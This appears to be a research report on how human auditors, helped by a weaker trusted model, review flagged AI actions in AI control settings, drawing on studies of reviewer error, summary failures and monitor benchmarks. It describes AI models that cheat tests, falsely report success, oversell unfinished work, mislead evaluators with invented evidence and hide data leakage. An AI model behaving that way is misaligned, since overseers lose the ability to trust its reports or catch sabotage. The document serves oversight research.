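# Auditing AI actions that the auditor cannot understand, and how far help from a weaker trusted model goes

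## Who audits an AI's flagged actions, and what would a correct verdict require?

Human auditing of AI actions is a safety measure in which a person reviews selected work by an AI model and approves or rejects it before the developer relies on it. The need for it has grown as AI models have taken over technical work at the companies that build them. Jan Leike (2026) of Anthropic reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, was writing almost all of its research code, whereas people had written most of it by hand a year earlier. Nobody can read all of that output closely, so a developer has to choose what people review and give them some help.

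One arrangement for auditing an AI's actions comes from AI control research, which studies how a developer can use a capable model safely without assuming that the model has good intentions. A highly capable model, called the audited model, does a piece of work, and an automatic filter flags a few of its actions for review. A weaker model reads each flagged action and prepares material for a human auditor, such as a summary or a list of the most important passages. This weaker model is called the trusted model because the developer is confident that it is not working against them. The auditor then has a few minutes to approve or reject the action.

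Suppose the audited model submits a 3,000-line change to a training pipeline, the software that gathers data, trains the next AI model and measures the result. The model's summary states without hedging that the change tidies the data-loading code, makes training 12 per cent faster, passes every test and alters nothing else. The filter has flagged the change because it touches the files that determine which records enter the training data, and the auditor has ten minutes to review it.

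Published figures suggest that the number of alerts alone does not explain the limit of ten. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity that went to staff for review, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. At ten minutes each, a thousand alerts take about 170 hours, a fraction of one person's working time over five months, and the company could spend far longer on each. But a filter that looks for subtle flaws in ordinary-looking work would have to flag more runs. If it flagged one run in a thousand out of twenty million, and each took half a day to review, the reviewers would need about forty working years. Delay matters too, because OpenAI's checks came after the agents had acted,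 whereas an auditor who must approve the pipeline change before it goes ahead holds up everyone who needs it.

### Why the assistant is the weaker model

An auditor who needs help with a hard piece of code would naturally turn to the developer's most capable model. Here that is usually the audited model itself or a close relative, and the auditor would be judging it on evidence that it had selected. A fresh copy does not solve the problem, because if the original has a reason to hide a flaw, the copy probably has the same reason. Even when no model means to deceive anyone, copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes as sources of correlated error.

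A weaker model is less able to carry out a plan against the developer unnoticed, and the developer has often had longer to study it. These are reasons to trust its intentions, but it can still misread the pipeline change in good faith. Such mistakes become more likely as the capability gap widens, meaning that the audited model gets further ahead of the reviewer, human or AI, at the kind of work under review. A developer might reasonably accept the risk of using the strongest model as the reviewer, but would then need some other reason to believe its reports.

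The audited model's own summary is a poor substitute for either. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI models that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. That is one researcher's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these figures are not the odds that the pipeline summary is false, but they do show that a confident tone is weak evidence of finished work.

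### When checking is easier than producing

Ten minutes may be enough, because judging a piece of work often takes far less skill and time than doing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anybody can quickly see whether the site works. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds examples closer to an auditor's work. One can compile and run a program, and a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically, can confirm a proof that took great effort to find.

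Part of the pipeline change is like this, because someone on the auditor's side can time the old and new versions and see whether the 12 per cent difference is there.

The Instagram example also shows the limit of this advantage. A visitor can see that the site loads but cannot see whether it also sends copies of private messages somewhere else. A few successful runs are good evidence that a program does what it should, but an audit is mostly concerned with whether it does anything else. To rule that out, the auditor would have to exclude bad behaviour on every input the program may ever meet, and an author with something to hide would have chosen an input that the auditor is unlikely to try. *LLM's Verification Problem* says that automatically generated tests verify larger systems only "to an extent", and in the example the audited model may well have written the tests that pass. Those tests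 would then be part of what is under review, not grounded evidence, which comes from a check the reviewing side ran itself.

Some work is also dangerous to check by trying it out. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients is very informative, but if the drug fails, the doctor learns this too late to help them. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but may not measure what the doctor cares about. For the pipeline, the direct test would be to train the next model with the change in place, release it and watch how it behaves. A short trial run on a little data would be safer, but it might not show how the released model would behave.

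### Crisp and fuzzy work

How easy it is to check an action also depends on whether there is an agreed answer to check against. Bowkis and colleagues, following earlier work by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can readily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. The worrying cases are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

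Definitions of "fuzzy" vary. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a series of posts on how to measure AI capabilities, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to establish even with a clear goal. The bus would not count as fuzzy under that definition. For an audit, disagreement among experts is a more useful sign of fuzziness. If two competent reviewers with unlimited time would return different verdicts on the pipeline change, no summary can lead the auditor to the right one.

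Even code, which looks like the clearest example of crisp work, is only partly crisp. In a comment under Leike's essay, a reader points out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as how to lay the code out for legibility, what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to flag. A reviewer therefore cannot separate out the fuzzy part and check only that. Bowkis and colleagues give a small example. A research agent writes an evaluation meant to reveal whether a model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and names the file scheming\_test.py. The model under test may see the name and so learn what the evaluation is for. The code runs and the name is in plain view, but a human reviewer has little reason to look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

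### Three obstacles

An auditor may misjudge the pipeline change for quite different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single natural category, and one reader asks in response that people distinguish checks that merely take a lot of resources from the rest. When the audit has a time limit, three obstacles are worth separating: there is too much material to review, the auditor lacks expertise, or no short explanation can show that the work is sound. One can usually identify the obstacle by asking what would have let the auditor reach the correct verdict.

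When an auditor misses something because there is too much material, more time would have helped. Suppose an auditor has ten minutes to review 3,000 lines, which is five lines a second. 2,990 of them rename variables and move files, and ten change which records the pipeline leaves out of the training data. With two days, the same auditor would find the ten and understand them. The time pressure is likely to grow because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out, automated researchers can generate more experiments, code and decisions needing review in a given period than people do.

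If the auditor lacked expertise, a different auditor would have helped, but two days would not have. Suppose the ten lines change a formula for weighting examples in a way that a specialist in training data would recognise as a blunder. An auditor without that background can read every line and miss the consequence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith gives an extreme example. He finds it hard to see how one could help average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to evaluate new research in string theory. Chan and colleagues warn that even researchers may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to spot errors in it if they stop doing the hands-on work. Missing expertise is convenient to study because somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore recommend experiments on tasks that are easy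 for an expert to judge and hard for a non-expert, so that the expert's verdict can show whether the help worked.

Even the specialist could not overcome the remaining obstacle in ten minutes, and perhaps not at all. Suppose the change replaces a hand-written rule for choosing data with scores from a learned model, and the scores improve results through thousands of small interactions. A page of text could report the improvement, but the explanation would not fit. In the extreme case Bowkis and colleagues describe, humans could not follow the arguments at any length, because they rest on unfamiliar concepts or on heuristics drawn from patterns across vast amounts of data.

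It is uncertain how soon auditors will be unable to understand the actions they review. Leike wrote in January 2026 that people could still read and understand what models produced, but he expected this to stop being true on many tasks. He also expected researchers to be able to follow the work of an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, since it falls within their own field. That may be right for specialists who can take their time, but a generalist with ten minutes will lose the ability to follow such work much sooner.

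### Verdicts and the two error rates

A verdict is correct when it matches the one a competent full reading would give. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the overseer's task as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues of trouble until the evidence warrants stepping in. The relevant information must therefore reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the example, the auditor must have the old list of excluded records, see that the new list is shorter, and know that the missing entries were there to keep test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on the test will score too well on it. A failure at any of these steps leads to the same approval, which doesn't show which step failed. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight badly designed in this way, with people held responsible for harm they have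 no means to prevent, creates an illusion of control.

The auditor can approve, reject or declare the matter uncertain. For much of the work described above, "uncertain" is the honest verdict, but its value depends on whether someone else can take up the case. Gaube and colleagues allow for an overseer who passes a risk on to another layer of the organisation, which here might mean a specialist who has a day free to examine the change. If there is no one to pass it to, an uncertain verdict amounts to a rejection if the change stays blocked, or an approval if it goes ahead.

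Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer rejects. Imagine 100 flagged actions, of which 10 are bad, and four reviewers who never answer "uncertain":

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Bad actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
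| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | none approved |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10 of 100 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 5 of 50 |
| Reads with some skill | 70% | 10% | 3 of 84 |

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but contributes nothing, since the developer could have discarded all the flagged work without paying for a review. A reviewer who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero and is just as useless. The gap between the two rates matters because, after a rejection, the odds that the action is bad equal the prior odds multiplied by the catch rate and divided by the false rejection rate. For the skilled reader the multiplier is 7, which raises the chance that a rejected action is bad from 10% to about 44%. For the coin-tosser it is 1, so the chance stays at 10%.

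A higher catch rate alone doesn't prove that an assistant has helped. A summary that only makes auditors more suspicious will also raise the rate at which they reject good changes, whereas one that helps them tell good changes from bad will widen the gap between the two rates. Incentives can also lower both rates. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and an auditor under such a target will reject fewer changes, both good and bad.

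The developer cannot compute a catch rate from daily work because it does not know which of the approved changes were bad. Chan and colleagues propose controlled exercises in which a model is instructed to subvert the research process. The reported result is the share of attempts that the company's oversight detects, which is a catch rate. A company whose reviewers rejected every change would score 100%, so the exercise also needs to include acceptable changes and count how many of them the reviewers reject.

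## How often do people misjudge code, research and plans when they have only minutes?

Measuring how often reviewers are wrong requires work whose flaws are already known. Security researchers can get this fairly easily by using a program with known vulnerabilities. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found them all. More experienced developers were not reliably better reviewers. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a greater willingness to report problems.

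The auditor of the pipeline change has only ten minutes and, unlike those developers, does not know what kind of flaw to look for.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues put people in a position much closer to the auditor's. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training AI models. People rate a model's outputs, the developer builds an automatic score that approximates their ratings, and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. Wen and colleagues asked whether this training makes a model right more often or only makes its mistakes harder to catch.

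The study had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), or perhaps 15 minutes' reading, so the evaluators could not have read them through. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run it. The experimenters took the correct reading answers from several people who had worked without a time limit, and they checked the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was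 which.

The training used an automatic score instead of these evaluators' verdicts. For reading, the score came either from earlier human judgements of similar arguments or from user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to learn from. A pilot had shown that evaluators tended to write two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This test-based score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

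| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, as the first and last rows show. Evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before the model was trained for approval and 52% after. Even before that training, then, people who had ten minutes and could run the code passed about three wrong programs in ten. After it, evaluators on one version of the reading task were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

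Training barely raised the share of the model's programs and reading answers that were correct. Evaluators nonetheless approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and the reading answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the score used in training.

The evaluators' comments help explain this. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so evaluators could tell it was wrong. The trained model argued consistently, and evaluators found its invented or selectively chosen evidence more convincing. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on the tests. In one example,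 the evaluator accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. A few gullible people do not explain it either, since the error rate rose for 90% of the programming evaluators and more than 70% of the readers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the flawed score rather than the training method.

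The exact numbers depend on the set-up, though. An evaluator of programs earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for answering "unsure". Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, but an auditor who can pass a hard case to a specialist has no reason to guess and might let fewer errors through. The experiment also did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. Extra time would probably have helped a good deal on the reading task, where people without a deadline had supplied the right answers. The models, with about 7 billion weights each, were small by present standards.

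### Review under a growing load

In ordinary work nobody knows which changes are bad, but company records show how reviewers behave when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared codebase. The company reached the goal ten months later, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

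The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

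A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all, and the records don't show which. Two coarse measures of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps human review had never caught much that would later have needed undoing, or perhaps automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84%, made up for the decline in human review. But both measures miss flaws that nobody notices. If the pipeline change lets test questions into the training data, for example, everything still runs and the next model's scores go up, so nobody has a reason to undo it.

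Other companies seem to have slowed down instead. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard University paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which found that developers with AI tools produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, reviewers left 35% more comments on each one, and the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%. He and colleagues' data show signs of the same slowdown. When they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. So more code does not always mean less scrutiny, and much depends on what the company is willing to delay. A pull request can wait for days and then get only a glance, so neither study shows how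 many minutes anyone spent reading.

Reviewers are under strong pressure to only glance at work, because managers will see review time as something to cut. Human steps hold back much of what AI tools could deliver. According to MIT Sloan's summary of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The paper attributes this gap to human bottlenecks.

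Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents, AI models that plan and carry out programming tasks. Twelve of the developers worked for the same large technology company. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, gives some idea of what happens in a quick review. Participants often took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They looked for anything odd by skimming summaries, lists of functions and the agent's stated reasons. They had to start reviewing again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change something elsewhere. One participant read and approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked, but others were content to let an agent run freely on prototypes.

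Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure whether these habits led to wrong verdicts. The trust in tests is still worrying, because the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also relied on tests, and the trained model's wrong programs passed them.

### Work outside the auditor's field

Even a generous time limit may not help an auditor who lacks the background. GPQA, published by Rein, Hou and colleagues in 2023, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields, answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

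Those non-experts had three times the auditor's ten minutes and did only a little better than chance. Their task was harder than an auditor's in one way, because the question writers tried to stump outsiders with search engines, whereas a typical flagged action isn't designed to be hard to check. An auditor also judges a finished piece of work, which may be easier than choosing an answer from scratch. But the non-experts knew that exactly one of the four answers to each question was right, and an auditor has no comparable hint about where a flaw might be.

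People sometimes accept work outside their field that they are not qualified to judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another interviewee said they usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar software library.

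For research, the best-placed judges are people who have already spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

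The graders rejected both papers. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on detection scored 1, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. In the detection study, the agent tried several methods without success and then argued that no method of that kind could work. The grader Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The persona study used traits that looked hand-picked and a measure that might have been circular.

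A reviewer without the graders' knowledge would have seen a lot of competent engineering. The agents had fixed faults in their computing set-up, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. A careful reader without specialist training could still have noticed that both papers exceeded the page limit, and doubted a claim of general impossibility based on a few failures. An outsider would find it harder to know that a result mostly repeats earlier work, or that hand-picked examples are the easiest case for the method.

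Outsiders would also have struggled to decide which faults were fatal. The AI reviewing tools that the agents consulted raised many of the graders' objections, but mixed them with numerous minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' own automated reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the human graders rejected outright. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. An auditor with ten minutes and a list of a dozen plausible objections would have similar trouble judging which ones mattered most. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in the depth their graders did takes days, so a ten-minute audit could not match it.

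The rejections should carry some weight, but they come from two papers. The graders also had their own preferred approaches to the questions and knew that an AI had written both papers. The set contained no good AI-written paper, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the AI reviewers' many rejections can't show whether those tools recognised quality or rejected everything. The human graders' false rejection rate is unknown for the same reason.

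Conference reviewers, who have hours and may not know the topic well, disagree a great deal even about papers written by people. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers also notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals and found that the criticisms of two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%. Both reviewers may have been right, but with so little overlap, one reviewer's failure to mention a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

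Reviewers in a hurry have often judged work by the quality of its writing. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that this shortcut has stopped working, because length and competent prose used to be signs of effort and now take almost no effort to produce. He proposes that reviewers largely disregard the writing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study don't quite fit this account. Their first versions were so hard to follow that the team asked for a rewrite, and the graders still complained about the prose, so bad writing can still count against AI research. But a clear summary is a poor reason for an auditor to approve the pipeline change, because the audited model can write one whether or not the change is sound.

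### Plans

There is little evidence on how well people judge plans. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about how they use plans, but did not test whether the developers were right. Many drafted a plan with the agent before any coding began, partly to reduce the reviewing they would have to do later. Several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said they looked only at the plan and did not care what happened in between.

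So a reviewer may approve a bad plan, or may approve a good plan that the agent does not follow. One developer described how a sensible plan can go wrong without ill intent. If the plan says to go from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop there. The plan was correct but incomplete, and the reviewer had filled in the missing detail without noticing.

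For the pipeline change, the plan might read "merge the two lists of excluded records and remove duplicates". Most reviewers would rightly approve that. But the merged list may or may not still contain the test questions, depending on what the code counts as a duplicate, which the plan doesn't specify. Short plans are quick to read because they omit such details, so an experiment on plan review would need to compare reviewers' verdicts with both experts' opinions of the plans and what the agents then did.

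Plans for long projects are even harder to judge, because the reviewer has to predict whether an approach will work. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. A reviewer who saw only those hypotheses would have had good reason to approve both projects. The agents went wrong later, when they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ambitious ones within hours.

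### Do AI errors gather where reviewers miss them?

The errors discussed so far are ones that models happened to produce. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in AI research will be harder to find than those in human research, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Human reviewers have always missed errors too, and they mention the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good evidence. They give five reasons why AI errors will be harder to catch: optimisation for approval, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated outputs, the volume of work, and arguments that no human can evaluate. They are writing about safety research that people may study for weeks, but most of their reasoning applies even more strongly to an auditor who has only minutes.

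Training on human approval removes the errors that human raters notice. If a batch of work has 100 errors and reviewers can spot 60 of them, training might remove 50 of the visible errors and 10 of the hidden ones. Reviewers can then spot 10 of the remaining 40, so the catch rate falls from 60% to 25%. But the work has improved, and the number of errors that reviewers miss has fallen from 40 to 30, so a falling catch rate does not prove that the developer is worse off. It becomes a serious problem when the model gains approval without getting better at the task, which is what Wen and colleagues measured.

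Their result is the strongest evidence for any of the five reasons, but it comes from small models and from rewards that the models could easily earn without being right. Evidence from newer models is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt's account of models that oversell unfinished work fits the pattern. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did the opposite, and dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Their errors were also obvious to the graders, though neither model had been trained on those graders' approval. It is unclear how much developers' current training methods make errors harder to notice. The effect probably differs between code, where tests supply part of the reward, and research, where people's impressions may supply more of it.

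Bowkis and colleagues give examples of unfamiliar mistakes, such as the evaluation file whose name revealed its purpose, but no measurements. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents declared themselves finished with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent, and ignored explicit length limits. One saved an access token, a kind of password, among the project's files. Few researchers would behave quite like this. But strange behaviour can also attract attention. The grader David Africa called the experimental choices in the persona paper "bizarre" and hard to understand. None of the studies described here showed the same reviewers human and AI errors of equal severity, which would be necessary to measure how much harder unfamiliar mistakes are to catch.

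Correlated outputs matter to a single audit mainly when the auditor uses one model to confirm another. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. If each agent is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred, but if they make the same mistakes, the second answer adds nothing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, far more often than human reviewers did. That figure counts criticisms, many of them correct, so it is only indirect evidence that errors are correlated.

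Bowkis and colleagues say that faster output means more errors in total and more pressure on the people who review it. A study by He and colleagues measured that pressure directly and found that the load doubled and human review became thinner. It is less clear whether a larger number of ordinary defects got through. The share of changes that undid earlier work did not rise, but the researchers estimated that each developer's bug fixes grew 2.6-fold while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with older defects or with new ones in AI-written code. Volume is also the reason a company can do most about, by reviewing more slowly or hiring more reviewers, as Chen and Stratton's figures suggest some have done.

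The fifth reason is a forecast that future AI research may rest on arguments no human can follow. The GPQA results are not evidence about this, because specialists could answer those questions. Neither are the results from Kirgis and colleagues, whose graders easily saw what was wrong with the agents' papers. The forecast is also difficult to test. An experiment on human error needs a correct verdict to compare people's answers with, and if no person can reach one, it has to come from a machine-checked proof or from waiting to see what happens. Fuzzy research rarely allows a proof, and waiting may be too dangerous.

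## Can a weaker model summarise the action without losing what matters?

A trusted model could summarise the 3,000-line pipeline change in a page that the auditor has time to read. That helps only if the summary is faithful, meaning that it leads the auditor to the verdict a competent full reading would give. An accurate summary can still be unfaithful. For example, "The change merges two lists of excluded records, tidies the data-loading code and speeds up training" could be entirely true and cover 2,990 of the lines, yet lead the auditor to approve a change that should be rejected. The auditor would correctly reject the change after reading "The new exclusion list is 400 entries shorter than the old one, and the missing entries are test questions", even though this summary omits almost everything else.

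A summary usually covers whatever takes up most of the text or explains its purpose. An audit needs the facts that determine the verdict, and these may occupy ten lines out of 3,000. To pick them out, the trusted model has to recognise which details have consequences, so writing the summary takes some of the understanding that the auditor lacks.

### How summaries go wrong

The simplest failure is to leave out the decisive detail. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model condensed ten purchases into one line and dropped the amount, so a reader could not tell whether the agent had broken a spending limit. The auditor also gets no warning, because the summary reads just as smoothly without the missing detail.

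A summary can also repeat the audited model's own description. Commit messages, comments and function names are already in plain language, so they are the easiest part of a change to summarise. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a case much like the pipeline change. An agent had to choose the best settings for a classifier, and one candidate used 80 extra training examples. Eight of them were altered copies of records from the validation set, which is reserved for measuring performance. The score rose from 86 to 90 out of 120, and the agent reported the gain without saying where the extra examples came from. A summary based on that report would have repeated the gain and missed the problem, which someone had to find by tracing the extra examples to their source.

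The audited model's text can bias a summary even when the trusted model doesn't copy it. If the comments present a change as routine tidying, the trusted model may describe it the same way and look less closely. One response is to separate the agent's account from other evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an AI judge that works under several conditions, including one where it sees only the machine's record of screens and files and another where it sees only the agent's reasoning and code. The judge is also warned that the material may contain text written to manipulate an AI agent, and told to treat such text as evidence. A trusted model could similarly first write its summary from the changed files and test logs, then compare it with the audited model's claims. The separation would be imperfect for code, because the audited model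 also wrote the code and chose the names in it.

Some summaries overstate certainty. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent ran four checks on a connection to an outside service, all four passed, and it reported that verification had succeeded. But the checks had read a stored response and no request had reached the live service, so the passes did not show that the connection worked. Summaries can similarly report a plan as a completed step or an attempt as a success. Hedges are also easy to cut when space is short.

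Omissions from the work itself are the hardest failures to notice, and AI review of code patches also struggles with them. A careful engineer might have added a check that the merged exclusion list still covers every test question. If the audited model didn't add one, none of the 3,000 lines will mention it, and neither will a summary of them. The trusted model can notice the omission only by comparing the change with the original request or with its own idea of what a good version would include.

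### Finding the decisions that matter

A model must find a decisive detail before it can include it in a summary. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, that measures how well models find such details, though it does not test the summaries themselves. The model being tested, called the monitor, reads an agent's work and must name the decisions that a user should check and point to the evidence.

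The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples each. SpecGAP pairs a software project with a detailed requirements document. The researchers deleted four or five requirements from each document, 484 in all, and the monitor has to find behaviours in the code that the document no longer specifies. One deleted requirement covered how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of models. SilentSwap keeps the document intact but changes five behaviours in the code so that they contradict it, while the project's existing tests still pass. In one example, the code gives credit for answers with a similar meaning, although the document requires an exact match. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees the record up to the objection and has to name the decision that the user should have been asked about.

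SilentSwap is closest to the pipeline change, and its reference answers are the most reliable because the researchers could test them by running the code. For each changed behaviour, they wrote a test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code. They repeated each test with the other four changes present to make sure it responded only to its own change. Human reviewers checked the reference answers for all three sets, and two reviewers agreed on 92.4% of the SpecGAP items, 93.6% of the SilentSwap items and 93% of the FeedbackTrace sessions.

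Each monitor worked once from the raw material and once from source-linked evidence. A program prepares this evidence by splitting the code or session record into small pieces and recording the location of each. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity, such as a condition, the operation it triggers and the result. It then links related groups, for example where one function calls another. The program builds these links by fixed rules and calls no language model. For code, the monitor receives the linked groups alongside the matching passages of the document and the original source.

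Four of the scores bear most directly on summaries, and all run from 0 to 1:

- Semantic F1, for SpecGAP, is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the monitor's findings match a deleted requirement, and how many deleted requirements it found. A partial match counts as half.
- The localization score, for SilentSwap, measures how closely the lines that the monitor points to overlap with the altered lines.
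- Change correctness, also for SilentSwap, measures whether the monitor describes both the old and the new behaviour correctly. A project scores 1 if all five descriptions are right, 0.5 if four are, and 0 otherwise.
- Verification point alignment, for FeedbackTrace, is 1 if the monitor's account of the decision could replace the reference answer, 0.5 if it is right but incomplete, and 0 if it describes something else.

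A fixed rule computes the localization score. Two language models graded the rest, and the table gives the average of their grades.

| Monitor (raw → source-linked) | Semantic F1 | Localization score | Change correctness | Verification point alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
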